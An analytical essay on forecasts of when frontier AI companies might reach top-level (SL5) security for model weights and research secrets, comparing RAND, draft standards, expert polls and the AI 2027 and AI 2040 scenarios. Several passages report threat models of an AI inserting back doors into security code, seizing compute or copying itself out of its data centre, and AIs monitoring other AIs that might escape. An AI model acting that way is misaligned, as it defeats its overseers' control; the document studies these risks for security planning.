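Averaging these figures would be a mistake because they measure different things. Three of them give the time until protection is an option, and the others give the time until it is working. The task force's dates are goals its members set for themselves. Dean's 12 months also starts from SL3, which most companies had not fully reached, according to the 2024 and 2025 estimates. A company at SL2 would have to reach SL3 first.

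The estimates' end dates are closer together than their lengths suggest. If work had begun when RAND published its full report in 2024, the five years would end in 2029. Thiergart's three years end in May 2028. The draft standard's dates, 2028 or 2029, cover both. But most of the five-year work may not have begun in 2024. If the five years are counted from the founding of the task force, they would end in March 2030.

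The task force's goal may have slipped. An option by the end of 2029 would come 19 months later than the one Thiergart described in May 2025, but an option in early 2028 would come slightly earlier. The time needed to use the option may also have grown. On the Institute for Security and Technology web page, the promised time from a company's decision to SL5 is three to six months, while in the draft standard it is up to six months. The web page has no date, but it mentions about 50 participants, which suggests that it is the older of the two.

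### Buildings, chips and people

The draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues concentrates on work that a company can't do in a hurry. The version updated in June 2026 contains 43 controls in ten groups, but it isn't a full specification of SL5 because it leaves out most of the ordinary controls that a secure organisation also needs. For protecting research insights, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues similarly advise companies that may one day need the top levels to plan their buildings, staff programmes and supplier checks now, even if full implementation is years away.

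Ordinary offices and data centres are a poor starting point. Any computer with a network path to the protected information has to be in what Thiergart and colleagues call a Red Zone, a space with an unbroken barrier of walls, floor and ceiling, and no windows unless safety rules demand them. Shielding stops radio signals from escaping, and everyone enters through a small chamber with two interlocking doors. Builders have to include as much of the shielding as possible from the start. Researchers also need access to the protected network, so a company would need such rooms for them as well as for its computers.

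Nevo divides the construction of a secure data centre into stages. The government would first study the feasibility, including whether it could convert existing sites. It would then build small pilot facilities that can run models but not train large ones from scratch, and finally the full-scale centres. Nevo does not say how long each stage would take, but where one stage depends on another, their durations add up. If the study took six months, the pilot a year and the main construction two years, the total would be three and a half years. Converting existing sites might save some of that time. In an emergency, a pilot could also protect a model whose importance became clear only after training, before the full-scale centres were ready, but the company would still be training other models in less secure places.

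The chips are slow to secure because the protection that the draft standard asks for isn't on the market yet. Thiergart and colleagues note that Nvidia's Blackwell chips still depend on the host computer's main processor for part of this protection, and that chipmakers don't count physical attacks among the threats they design against. An attacker could also combine several permitted operations to extract data. A company could wait for new chips that prevent this, or it could allow only programs that it has checked both individually and in combination. The second option doesn't require the chipmaker's cooperation but may complicate the engineering.

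This is an example of a wider disagreement over whether companies can find substitutes for the slowest measures. Thiergart said in her talk that there was no time to move the supply chain to the United States or to work only with US citizens, so other controls would have to compensate. If they can, the time to SL5 may be closer to two years than to five. If a state can get around those controls, a company might believe it had reached SL5 on schedule when it hadn't.

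Staff vetting depends on how many people need access. Thiergart and colleagues sort positions into five levels of sensitivity. Only people cleared for the highest level may enter a Red Zone without an escort, and two of them must be present at all times. Even people at the second-highest level need an escort for the whole visit. A company can therefore vet a large part of its research staff to the highest standard, or accept that many of them will work under escort.

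RAND's experts disagreed about how many people should have authorised access to the weights. Some insisted that weights can't be secure unless the company cuts that number to the low tens. Others thought such a cut unnecessary, unworkable or unjustified. Vetting 30 people is a smaller task than vetting 2,000. Software that lets researchers use a model without being able to copy it would reduce the number who need direct access, so progress on that software could shorten the work of vetting.

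Thiergart thinks US government clearances are too slow for AI companies, many of whose technical staff are not US citizens. Nevo cites the US nuclear regulator as a precedent and suggests that a suitable screening system might require exceptions to employment law, which a company can't get faster by hiring more security engineers.

The company might also have to change how it trains its models. Besides the single-site rule for machines with direct access to the weights, Thiergart and colleagues require any transfer between sites above a bandwidth limit to travel on encrypted disks or other physical media. With current methods, this is impractical for developers who train one model across several data centres, because the sites exchange far too much data. Thiergart and colleagues mention a speculative alternative in which sites exchange updates once a day by physical delivery, but they leave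 open whether training across sites is possible under these rules. If it isn't, a company needs either one very large secure site or a new training method.

The experts also disagree about whether SL5 is mainly an engineering problem. Ladish told his audience that securing the weights required no new fundamental science, and RAND tried to avoid measures that depend on novel research. But Thiergart and colleagues write that only breakthroughs could fully deal with hidden attacks in outside data, and that it is uncertain whether these will come. Much of the difference comes from their definition of SL5, which includes protection against sabotage. Because nobody can predict when a breakthrough will come, a forecaster who counts only theft can reasonably give a shorter time than one who also counts sabotage, even if both agree about the buildings, chips and staff.

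### What AI might speed up

AI Lab Watch expects AI to speed up some kinds of security work dramatically before SL5 becomes necessary. It therefore advises companies to start with the work that AI won't speed up much, and with any work that makes later automation possible. The newsletter doesn't say which tasks are which, but software is the obvious candidate for automation. Nevo wants better tools to search AI companies' code for flaws, replace insecure components and prove mathematically that programs behave as intended. The code can run to billions of lines, which is too much for people to check by hand.

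Faster software work doesn't necessarily bring SL5 forward. Suppose a company starts several projects at once: a building that takes 30 months, chips that take 36, vetting that takes 18 and software that takes 24. It will be ready after 36 months, when the chips arrive. If AI cuts the software work from 24 months to six, the company still waits 36 months. But if it can use improved software in place of the new chips, it will be ready after 30, because the building is now the slowest part. So the saving depends on whether AI can help with the slowest task or make it unnecessary. (These durations are invented, and a real project would also need time to test everything together.)

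RAND generally recommends that a company complete one level before investing in the next, but it makes an exception for a company that has to climb several levels within a few years, which may need to begin the slow measures from higher levels while it is still working on the lower ones. If such a company followed the general rule, it would start on its SL5 buildings only after finishing SL4, and AI help with software would not make up the lost time.

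Using AI for security also creates new risks. Thiergart and colleagues warn that attackers may write malicious inputs specifically to fool AI systems that review or strengthen code. Dean considers whether an AI asked to write security software could add a back door for its own use. People would then have to check the AI's work, which would use up some of the time it saved. Dean's 12-month estimate already assumes AI systems with superhuman hacking skills, so a forecaster who shortens it to account for help from AI would count that help twice.

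### When someone decides

Even a perfect estimate of how long the work takes gives no date for SL5 until somebody decides to do it. With an option in preparation, two dates matter: when the option becomes ready and when the company decides to use it. SL5 then starts at the later of the two, plus the time needed to switch over:

date of SL5 = later of (option ready, decision made) + switching time

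Suppose the option is ready in January 2029 and switching takes six months. A company that decides to switch in June 2029 reaches SL5 in December 2029. One that decides in January 2028 has to wait for the option and reaches SL5 in July 2029, unless its decision brings in enough money to speed up the preparation. If nobody has prepared anything and the work takes three years, a company that decides in June 2029 reaches SL5 in June 2032, two and a half years later than it would have with preparation. Preparation saves no time if no company ever decides to switch.

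There are good reasons to expect a late decision. Ladish guessed that SL5 would cost about a third of an AI company's total budget. He thought companies' existing incentives might be enough for SL3 and in some cases SL4, but were very unlikely to be enough for SL5. AI Lab Watch adds that much of the cost would be slower development. An agreement between companies could keep any one of them from falling behind, but it would be hard to trust, because a company can't easily prove its security level to outsiders and each would have reason to suspect the others of doing less than they agreed to.

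A government could decide for them, by law or by paying for the work, but the January participants on average thought a quick and successful intervention was unlikely even after a known Chinese theft. If a government acts only after a theft, at least one model will already have been stolen when the work begins.

The Institute for Security and Technology page predicts that, on the default path, companies will probably automate AI research before they reach SL5. Thiergart and colleagues regard automated AI research as a primary use for SL5, and they cite OpenAI's announcement that it expects to have automated researchers by 2028. If OpenAI is right, an SL5 option that becomes ready in 2029 will arrive after automated research has begun, even if a company uses it at once.

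A single probability for SL5 by some date combines the chance of a timely decision with the chance of finishing the work in time. Two people could both have given 41.5 per cent for the Stargate-sized cluster in January 2025 for different reasons. The first might have been certain that the government would launch a programme by the end of 2026 but doubted that it could finish in a year, while the second was certain that a year was enough but doubted that the government would act. News of a large government programme in mid-2026 would have raised the second person's estimate to nearly 100 per cent without changing the first person's. We can't tell from the poll which view was more common.

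The draft standard is a reason to forecast below 41.5 per cent now. Security staff from the leading companies contributed to it, and its goal is to have the SL5 option ready in 2028 at the earliest. Even if that goal is met exactly, the cluster will miss the poll's deadline. Reaching SL5 before 2028 would require a faster effort, with less than 15 months left as of October 2026.

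## How AI 2027's security timeline was built

In April 2025, three months after the January poll, Dean published a timeline in which the leading US company reaches the top security level for both weights and secrets in December 2027. The timeline appeared in one of several supplements to AI 2027, a scenario that its five authors describe as their best guess at what superhuman AI might bring. They wrote the story one period at a time until they reached an ending, then scrapped it and started again. They also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from over 100 people. The scenario has two endings, and the security figures follow the one in which the United States and China keep racing.

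### The timeline

Like OpenBrain, DeepCent is an invented name, in this case for the leading Chinese company.

| Date | OpenBrain, weights (WSL) | DeepCent, weights (WSL) | OpenBrain, secrets (SSL) | DeepCent, secrets (SSL) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 2.2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| December 2025 | 2.7 | 1.2 | 2.0 | 0.8 |
| December 2026 | 3.3 | 3.4 | 2.4 | 1.5 |
| April 2027 | 3.8 | 4.2 | 3.3 | 2.7 |
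| August 2027 | 4.3 | 4.6 | 3.9 | 4.4 |
| December 2027 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 4.8 |

Most of OpenBrain's security improvement comes in 2027. Security for its secrets rises by 0.9 of a level in the two years to December 2026 and by 2.6 levels in the following year. Security for its weights rises by 1.1 levels and then 1.7 over the same periods. AI 2027 describes its forecast up to the end of 2026 as substantially better grounded than what follows, because from 2027 AI is expected to speed up AI research and make trends much harder to extrapolate.

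Dean describes the factors that should raise security or hold it back, puts numbers on some of them, and assigns the levels by judgement. He gives no formula, so readers can check whether the factors are plausible and consistent with each other, but can't recalculate 3.3 from them.

### Staff with access, and the spies among them

The most important number for secrets is how many people know them. Dean counts employees as having privileged access if they are allowed to see more than 10 per cent of the most useful 20 KB of sensitive information from the past 30 days. Compromised employees are those in this group who are actively leaking to the other side, as spies or under coercion.

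| | Dec 2024 | Dec 2025 | Dec 2026 | Apr 2027 | Aug 2027 | Dec 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBrain staff with access | 1,000 | 1,500 | 2,000 | 300 | 200 | 100 |
| Compromised | 5 | 10 | 20 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| DeepCent staff with access | 200 | 1,000 | 400 | 300 | 200 | 100 |
| Compromised | 0 | 10 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Dean starts by assuming that 0.5 per cent of the people with access at OpenBrain are spies. According to him, this is roughly the rate among the 1,000 most important employees of the Manhattan Project. He raises the share to 1 per cent in 2026 as national security agencies pay more attention to AI. After that, the number of spies falls mainly because the company cuts access. Between December 2026 and April 2027, 85 per cent of the staff lose their access, so the number of spies drops from 20 to 3 while the share stays at 1 per cent.

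The Manhattan Project is only a rough guide. Some of its spies may never have been identified, so the true rate may have been higher. But several of the known spies volunteered out of sympathy for the Soviet Union, and fewer AI researchers today may sympathize with China.

We can check these figures against the January poll, which gave a 51 per cent chance of at least one spy or coerced person among 200 researchers. If each researcher is equally likely to be compromised, independently of the others, the chance per person is about 0.36 per cent (1 − 0.9964²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.51), a little below the Manhattan rate. At that rate, a group of 100 would have a 30 per cent chance of including at least one, whereas the table has none in December 2027.

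Dean writes that one spy among the 200 would make SSL5 almost impossible. If a spy always defeats SSL5, a company with 100 people on its access list would need each person's chance of being compromised to be at most about 0.05 per cent, or one in 2,000, to have the required 95 per cent chance of keeping its secrets. That is a tenth of the Manhattan rate. If the chance were higher, the company would need surveillance good enough to stop a spy from passing on more than 1 KB. Halving the staff from 200 to 100 is therefore not enough on its own, and Dean also adds surveillance by superhuman AI, relocates researchers and cuts networks off from the outside.

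At the end of 2024, Dean thought a $5,000 bribe to an office cleaner might be enough to get important secrets, even without a spy among the researchers. That is within the $10,000 budget of an OC2 attacker, which fits the security level of 1.5 he gave the company. He forecasts that the level will rise to 2.4 by December 2026, but he expects no change in office or employee security big enough to stop an OC3 attacker. That expectation explains why the level stays below 3, but not why it rises above 2.

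### How fast a thief must copy the file

For weights, the table includes the file size and the data rate a thief needs. Dean expects models to grow until early 2027, roughly in line with past trends, and then to shrink as automated research finds ways to get the same performance from smaller models. The last column below is the file size divided by the data rate.

| Date | Size of the weights | Required rate, per month | Time to copy the whole file |
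|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 1 TB | 0.5 TB | 2 months |
| December 2025 | 4 TB | 1 TB | 4 months |
| December 2026 | 8 TB | 2.5 TB | 3.2 months |
| April 2027 | 10 TB | 5 TB | 2 months |
| August 2027 | 8 TB | 4 TB | 2 months |
| December 2027 | 5 TB | 2.5 TB | 2 months |

The rates for December 2025 and December 2026 are too low for WSL's two-month limit. They should be at least 2 and 4 TB a month, respectively. In the rounded version of the table, the December 2024 file is 2 TB instead of 1, so it would also take four months.

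The difference could change a company's score. Suppose that in December 2026 a company's defences limit thieves to copying 3 TB a month. Copying 8 TB would take 2.7 months, so the company passes the definition's two-month test, but it fails if judged by the listed rate of 2.5 TB a month. Anyone scoring the forecast for that date needs to choose between the definition and the listed rate. The definition seems better because Dean applies it to every date.

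### Why companies wait

Dean expects US companies to stay at WSL2 through 2025 because they have little reason to do more. DeepSeek, a Chinese company that publishes its weights, had brought freely available models close to the American ones, which made secrecy less valuable. Researchers also work faster when many of them can use the weights directly. In the notes to the scenario, Kokotajlo and Lifland, two of its authors, put about 5 per cent of OpenBrain's staff, or 150 of about 3,000 people, on its security team in early 2026. The team is highly capable, but at this stage it mostly can't introduce policies that would slow research.

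The incentives change in 2026, when models begin to speed up AI research noticeably. A US company with a six-month lead can then use its better models to extend that lead, and it loses more if someone copies them. By early 2026 in AI 2027, China could increase its research speed by nearly 50 per cent if it stole the weights of Agent-1, OpenBrain's new model. OpenBrain reaches security level 3 by mid-2026.

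China also reaches level 3 in 2026, but mainly because it fears sabotage. The government starts to merge the country's AI companies into one national effort and builds a zone with a giant data centre, secure offices and housing for researchers. DeepCent's weight security rises by 2.2 levels in a year, compared with 0.6 for OpenBrain. Dean expects China to reach WSL5 a few months before the United States, partly because OpenBrain's data centres are much more spread out. Kokotajlo and Lifland write that fibre cables link these sites, and that it is unclear whether the junctions are safe from eavesdroppers.

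These incentives are plausible, but the forecast depends on them arising early enough for companies to act. A board that sees the danger only after a theft would be a year or more behind this timeline.

### The theft that brings in the government

In AI 2027, China steals Agent-2, the next model, in February 2027. An insider with administrator's rights, who may be willing, coerced or unaware, gives the thieves access to about 25 servers that run copies of the model. They get the encryption keys from Nvidia's protected computing environment through a side channel, which is information leaked by the way the hardware behaves. During a routine update, each server then sends out about 4 per cent of the weights, or roughly 100 gigabytes. At just under 1 gigabyte per second, each part takes a couple of minutes. The active part of the operation takes less than two hours.

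The stolen file is about 3 TB, although the supplement lists the leading model at 8 TB two months earlier and 10 TB two months later. The discrepancy hardly affects the theft, because copying 10 TB at the same speed would take about seven minutes. *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (AI Frontiers) likewise describes copying terabytes as trivial for someone with unthrottled access.

The speed is harder to reconcile with the supplement. Dean calls restricting high-bandwidth connections out of data centres the main challenge of WSL3, and he puts OpenBrain at 3.3 in December 2026. Yet in February the data centre can still send out around 100 gigabytes per second. OpenBrain closes many of these connections only after the theft, and Kokotajlo and Lifland say that this step raises its security to WSL4. So the same measure seems to account for both WSL3 and WSL4. Perhaps OpenBrain had restricted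 some connections by 2026 and left others open, but then it would be poorly protected against a thief who found an open one.

OpenBrain can't close the links between the data centres that train its models, because they have to exchange weights quickly, so it adds monitoring and another layer of encryption. By May 2027 its newest model, Agent-3, is about 10 TB, and Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that a similar theft would take over three months, at an average of about 1.3 megabytes per second. They concede that these measures don't guarantee protection against an OC5 operation, which China could mount. For several months, the safety of the most advanced weights therefore depends on advance warning from US intelligence agencies, which are confident that they would notice the preparations.

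The theft also changes the government's role. Before it, the US president adds security requirements to OpenBrain's defence contract but puts off any major action. Afterwards, military and intelligence staff join the company's security team. In May the government requires everyone who works on the company's models to have a security clearance within two months, and in August it wiretaps employees and catches the last Chinese spy. If there were no theft, or nobody noticed it, most of this would presumably happen later. The only other reason Dean gives for the government to step in is its growing interest in what the models can do.

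### AI labour in place of staff

OpenBrain can cut its access list by 95 per cent in a year because AI does most of the research. A company that relied on people would do far less research after such a cut. In Dean's forecast, AI speeds up algorithmic research twofold by December 2026, fivefold by April 2027, 25-fold by August and 1,000-fold by December. According to AI 2027, removing all the remaining people in June 2027 would still halve the speed of OpenBrain's research.

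AI also takes over much of the security work, and the last step to SSL5 comes mostly from AI that monitors employees and makes better security decisions than people can. The timeline for securing secrets therefore depends on the timeline for AI research. If automated research arrives two years late, the company has to keep sharing secrets with its 2,000 people for two more years, during which a foreign agency might recruit any of them.

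A note added to AI 2027 in July 2025 revised that part of the forecast. It set the median date a year and a half later for an AI that can do all the work of the best human coders, only faster and more cheaply, but still described 2027 as a serious possibility. If everything else stayed the same, that delay would move the staff cuts and SSL5 to the first half of 2029. Security for weights might be delayed less, because closing network connections doesn't require an AI researcher. However, the government's involvement depends partly on how impressive the models are, so WSL5 would probably come later too.

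### From poll averages to dated events

The January poll asked for probabilities, but a story needs events. Dean explains in his notes how he got from one to the other.

| What the January poll asked | Average answer | What happens in the timeline |
|---|---|---|
| Will a Stargate-sized cluster meet SL5 before 2028? | 41.5% | OpenBrain reaches WSL5 around the end of 2027 |
| If a state steals US weights in 2027, will the government find out in under a month? | 46.9% | It finds out within four weeks |
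| If the government learns of a Chinese theft, will it intervene urgently and reach SL5 within six months? | 32.8% | The work takes about 12 months |
| Will 200 top researchers in a US project include a spy or coerced person? | 51.0% | One remains among 200 until August 2027 |

The scenario's faster pace is a fair reason for Dean to raise the first two probabilities. But he doesn't state the new figures, and a story in which OpenBrain reaches WSL5 would look the same whether he thought that outcome 55 or 90 per cent likely. The adjustment also means that the poll doesn't independently support the date.

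The scenario gives more detail than the supplement on how the government finds out. An AI that monitors network traffic detects the unusual transfer early in the morning and alerts the company's leaders, who tell the White House.

The 12-month estimate needs another assumption, which is that the chance of completing SL5 is the same in every six-month period, given that it hasn't happened yet. A 32.8 per cent chance in six months then becomes about 55 per cent in 12 months (1 − 0.672² ≈ 0.55), so 12 months would be close to the median. Dean may have reasoned this way, but he gives no calculation. The assumption is doubtful, though. Construction projects are less likely to finish in their first six months than in their second, which would make 55 per cent too low. But the 32.8 per cent also accounts for the chance that the government doesn't intervene. If it stays out in half of the cases,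 the probability can never exceed 50 per cent.

Dean's hacking forecast for DeepCent's best AI in December 2027, together with the poll, implied a 50 per cent chance that the AI could copy itself out of its data centre. He lowered this to 10 per cent because DeepCent would have WSL5 by then. If DeepCent were still at WSL4, its data centre would be like the one in the poll question, and he would have no reason to lower the figure. An error in the security timeline therefore carries over into the forecast of whether people keep control of AI.

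### Where the text and the tables disagree

Dean gives two dates for secrets to reach SSL5, 2028 and December 2027, and his reasoning fits spring 2028 better. In his text, OpenBrain cuts its access list to around 100 people by the end of 2027, then works for roughly another three to six months to reach SSL5. If the cut is complete in December, SSL5 arrives between March and June 2028. His table instead rises from 3.9 to 5.0 in the last four months of 2027, which leaves no time for the extra work.

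Dean allows both countries 12 months to get from WSL3 to WSL5, which doesn't match his table well either. OpenBrain takes 18 months, from the middle of 2026 to December 2027. If we count from the theft, which brings in the government, it takes only ten. The 12-month figure is right only if we start in December 2026, when OpenBrain is at 3.3 and the theft hasn't happened yet. The figure fits China better. If we draw a straight line between the table's columns, DeepCent passes 3.0 in about October 2026, and in the text it reaches WSL5 a few months before the end of 2027.

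The text and the table also don't match on how well China protects its secrets. According to the text, China mostly stays at SSL2 until it steals the American weights, but in the table it is at 0.3, 0.8 and 1.5 at the end of 2024, 2025 and 2026, and never reaches level 2 before the theft. The table's lower numbers are more believable, because the text also describes the leading Chinese models as open source and companies as likely to share information freely.

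A few months' difference in one column matters little in a story about the arrival of superhuman AI, but it matters more to someone who wants to score the forecast or plan a budget around it. Dean acknowledges high uncertainty in many of his predictions and invites reasoned disagreement, though the decimals in his tables suggest more precision than he claims in the text.

### Would China steal the weights again?

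In the scenario, China steals one model but never manages to steal its successors. In an online discussion after the release, a reader called this naive, especially given distillation. One of the scenario's authors agreed that China would very plausibly steal Agent-3 or Agent-4 too, and said the choice had been a toss-up.

The author gave two reasons for including only one theft in the scenario. First, OpenBrain and the US government could quickly and cheaply make another theft much harder, mainly by increasing the time needed to prepare it. Second, China was only two or three months behind through 2027, so another theft would have gained it too little to justify the higher cost.

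The second reason looks weak by the scenario's own numbers. In August 2027, AI 2027 has OpenBrain's algorithmic research running at 25 times its normal speed and China's at ten times. At OpenBrain's speed, a two-month lead equals about 50 months of research at the normal speed. As research speeds up, a lead of the same length contains more progress, so a theft that closes it becomes more valuable. Some Chinese officials in the story do want to try another theft, perhaps by getting people into a data centre.

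Greenblatt, who had commented on the scenario before its release, questioned the first reason. He found top-level security by December 2027 "vaguely plausible", given how much AI labour would go into it. But he guessed that China would have stolen the later stages of training again, from Agent-3 or Agent-4, and probably the full weights too. He had become less optimistic about upload limits, which cap the data that can leave a data centre, because models were getting smaller and thieves might be able to compress them further.

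Upload limits protect a model's weights only if the file is large. If a limit makes copying a 10 TB model take three months, a thief could copy a 1 TB model in nine days. Compressing the weights to half their size would cut that to less than five days, with some loss of quality. The company can lower the limit, but a low enough limit also blocks traffic it needs for its own work.

Distillation gets around even a low limit. Developers train a model first on huge amounts of text and then with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process rewards success. Greenblatt's concern was that a thief could transfer what the model learned in this second stage to a different model. A billion tokens of the stolen model's work take up about 4 gigabytes. Under the limit for Agent-3, they could leave the building in less than an hour. (The billion is an invented figure,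 and nobody knows how many tokens such a transfer would take for a model of that kind.)

A thief who distills a model may get most of its value if its abilities come mostly from reinforcement learning. If they come mostly from the first stage of training, which requires an enormous model, distillation captures only part of the value and upload limits still protect the rest. Greenblatt was unsure which would be the case. He expected distillation to make a moderate difference to the forecast, because protecting secrets is probably harder than preventing distillation, and the scenario already has OpenBrain protecting its secrets by December 2027.

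He also pointed out that OpenBrain builds only three main models before its security becomes really good, and that there is time for only a few months-long operations before then. Two thefts would therefore take two of the three models. A second theft would change little about the security levels, because a company at WSL4 doesn't claim to stop an OC5 attacker. It would affect the story more, because China would have a better model in the months when each side's lead matters most.

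The author who replied to the reader considered sabotage a less explored problem than theft. The team had assumed that the two countries' attacks on each other would roughly cancel out, but was quite unsure of this. If attackers had the advantage, both projects could slow down a good deal. A company could then meet every WSL requirement and still lose months of work, since WSL covers only theft. In Dean's table, US cyberattacks slow DeepCent's research by 40 per cent in December 2027, when its weights are at the top security level.

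### What AI 2040 assumes

*AI 2040*, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, is "a recommendation, not a prediction". In it, the United States and China agree to regulate AI together and delay superintelligence until 2040. Without decisive action by the two governments, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 in the story. The *AI 2040 Plan A thread* lists six authors, including Dean and Greenblatt.

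Unlike AI 2027, its successor AI 2040 has the United States make only good choices, while everyone else behaves naturally and tries to thwart it when that is in their interest. *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes this approach. It is an Astral Codex Ten blog post by Scott Alexander, who co-wrote AI 2027 and contributed some writing to AI 2040. Kokotajlo told Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, that many plans fall apart once someone works through what implementing them would look like, an exercise he calls "scenario scrutiny". Because AI 2040 assumes good US choices, its good security is part of the plan and doesn't show that the authors expect companies to achieve it. They do claim that it would be possible if governments chose it.

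The plan would put nearly all AI chips in licensed data centres that inspectors from both countries can audit. Astral Codex Ten reports that the authors expect to trace 98.5 per cent of existing chips, and that the monitoring technology would take one to two years to prepare. Network connections would be so slow that copying a model's weights out would take decades. Copying a 10 TB file over 20 years works out to about 16 kilobytes per second, one-eightieth of the limit that protects Agent-3 in AI 2027. Guards would search people entering and leaving for USB drives and similar devices.

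These measures are mainly meant to contain the AI. The plan relies on AI systems about as capable as the best human experts. Because these systems might try to escape, AIs from other companies and countries monitor everything they do. According to Astral Codex Ten, none of this would control a true superintelligence, so the two countries delay building one. Foreign theft is less of a concern than in AI 2027 because both countries raise the permitted capabilities at the same rate and make the resulting models available worldwide, and because a thief would have few unmonitored chips on which to run stolen weights. But the plan also brings inspectors from a rival state into the data centres. In RAND's terms, the inspectors have insider access, which a company aiming for SL5 would normally try hard to deny them.

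In AI 2027, OpenBrain cuts its staff and monitors those who remain to keep its algorithmic secrets from China. The new plan instead requires companies to make their research ideas "totally transparent to the public", according to a quotation in the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement. An SSL forecast would make no sense for such a company, because it would have no algorithmic secrets to protect.

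The commenter who quoted this rule objected that if researchers publish everything, someone may find and release a method so efficient that people can build dangerous AI on modest hardware, which no data-centre inspection would detect. The commenter wanted security clearances for researchers and criminal penalties for spreading advanced knowledge, with Chinese officials present in US laboratories and American officials in Chinese ones. Someone replied that once both governments know the efficient method, either could run it in secret. Another participant worried that such restrictions would make it harder for the public to judge how risky the systems are. The first commenter accepted that it would still be very bad if only the two governments knew the method, but thought this better than everybody knowing it, and valued secrecy mainly for the delay.

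## How to read the probabilities in a scenario forecast

Dean's timeline has the leading US company reaching WSL5 in December 2027. The date comes from a scenario in which AI takes over nearly all AI research during 2027. Most of the people who wrote it thought this would probably take longer, so the date should not be read as a median.

### Why the story is set in 2027

Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, explained the choice of 2027 in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a podcast episode released in August 2026. When the team began writing, 2027 was roughly the median of its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, for AI that can do all human work. His median had moved later by the time the scenario was published, but everyone on the team still saw 2027 as the most likely single year or close to it, so the story follows their mode. According to AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines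 forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, a post from January 2026, the medians when the scenario was published were 2028 for Kokotajlo and 2031 for Lifland.

The team made few changes to the story because, Lifland said, shifting the events to 2028 or 2029 would have meant a large rewrite. At the launch, Scott Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that the date "would be annoying to change". He suggested that readers think of the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", which implies about a one-in-five chance that events move at least that quickly.

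The mode comes before the median because a milestone could arrive a few years earlier than forecast at most, but decades later. Lifland gave AXRP a rough range for AI that fully automates coding, with a 20 per cent chance by the end of 2027, a median around 2032 and a 75 per cent chance only by the late 2030s or 2040. He expects growth in computing power and research staff to slow in the 2030s, which extends the late end of the range further.

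Comparing an old mode with a new median can make a revision look larger than it was. By the time of the interview, Kokotajlo's median for AGI (AI that outperforms top experts at nearly all cognitive tasks) was 2030, two years later than at publication. Comparing the old mode, 2027, with the new median gives a delay of three years. AI Futures Project found such comparisons in the Guardian, the Independent, the Washington Post and the Daily Mirror. Kokotajlo's forecasts have since moved earlier. In the AI Futures Project update for the first quarter of 2026, his median for AI that a company would rather keep than all its human software engineers went from late 2029 to mid-2028.

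All these figures are about AI capabilities. Dean gives no median or mode for WSL5, only a date that fits the story.

### Likely steps can make an unlikely story

Lifland said the team wanted the scenario to be as plausible as possible for its level of detail. Specific statements are less likely to be true than vague ones, but they give people something to work with. For the most important points, such as timelines and government involvement, the team tried to write what they thought most likely. They also had to fill in details that they knew were individually improbable. For example, Lifland remembers giving perhaps 10 or 20 per cent to the possibility they picked for the AI's goals.

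The same applies to the February 2027 theft, which involves an insider and 25 servers. If China instead bribed a technician and took the weights in April, those details would be wrong, but a forecast that China steals the leading model in early 2027 would still be right. A reader therefore has to decide which parts of the story are the forecast.

Choosing the most likely event every time would not have worked either. Lifland gave the example of a dramatic event with a 3 per cent chance of happening each month. It probably won't happen in any given month, so an author who always chooses the most likely outcome never includes it. But the chance of at least one such event over the 33 months from April 2025 to December 2027 is 1 − 0.97³³, or about 63 per cent. Lifland called a story without surprises "too normal". He thought the team had probably still included too few surprises, though each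 one also gives critics an easy target.

Durations cause a similar problem. Suppose that SL5 requires a government decision and then a construction project, and that each has a 60 per cent chance of taking one year and a 40 per cent chance of taking four. One year is both the mode and the median for each step, so a writer who goes step by step will have SL5 arrive after two years. If the steps are independent, the actual chances are:

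| Total time | How it happens | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | Both steps are fast | 36% |
| 5 years | One is fast and one is slow | 48% |
| 8 years | Both are slow | 16% |

The median is five years, although no part of the two-year story is unlikely on its own. Lifland's forecasts show the same effect. His medians for automated coding and for AGI were about three years apart, but his median for the time between them was about 1.25 years.

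The gap shrinks if the speeds of the steps are correlated. In the example, if a fast decision always goes with fast construction, the two-year story has a 60 per cent chance and is the median again. Lifland thinks the speeds of successive AI milestones are strongly correlated. The correlation is less clear for security, because an alarmed government may decide quickly and still have to wait for the chips.

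### Four kinds of percentage on one page

Dean's supplement contains percentages with four different meanings, and nothing in the way they are printed tells them apart.

| Figures | What they mean | What they do not mean |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | The chance of defeating one attempt that a company needs in order to be at a level | The chance that the company reaches the level |
| 78%, 63%, 22% | The share of participants in November 2024 who agreed with a statement | The chance that the statement is true |
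| 41.5%, 46.9%, 32.8% | Averages of the probabilities that about ten people gave in January 2025 | Dean's own forecast |
| 80%, 50%, 30% | Chances that OpenBrain's AI escapes control in three different ways by December 2027, if the "racing" version of the story comes true | The chances of this in the real world |

The 95 per cent is a standard that the company may not meet, so a forecaster needs a separate probability that it does. Suppose the forecaster gives the company a 60 per cent chance of being at WSL5 and thinks that it would otherwise stop half of all top-priority attempts. The chance of stopping the next attempt is then 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5, or 77 per cent.

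The figures in the last row need the most care because they look like ordinary forecasts but assume an AI that speeds up research a thousandfold. In the story, OpenBrain's best AI in December 2027 has an 80 per cent chance of being able to seize enough computing power to run unmonitored work that people can't stop without shutting the machines down. It has a 50 per cent chance of being able to take over an entire cluster, including the controls that switch it off, and a 30 per cent chance of being able to copy itself out of the buildings. Lifland told AXRP that he thought Kokotajlo still gave AGI a 20 per cent chance of arriving by the end of 2027. The AI in the story is well beyond AGI by then, so using that figure, the real-world chance that such an AI exists and can copy itself out by December 2027 is below 0.2 × 0.3, or 6 per cent.

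### From a probability to a median date

The participants who gave a Stargate-sized cluster a 41.5 per cent chance of meeting SL5 before 2028 didn't give a median date. To estimate one, we have to assume how the probability is spread over time.

The simplest assumption is that the yearly chance of SL5 arriving stays the same until it arrives. The probability that SL5 has not arrived by the start of 2028, three years after January 2025, is 0.585. Since 0.836³ ≈ 0.585, the yearly chance is about 16 per cent.

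For a construction project, a chance that rises over time makes more sense. A common way to model this is the Weibull distribution, which has a "shape" number k that controls how steeply the chance rises. Fitted to the poll, the probability that SL5 has not arrived after t years is:

0.585^((t/3)^k)

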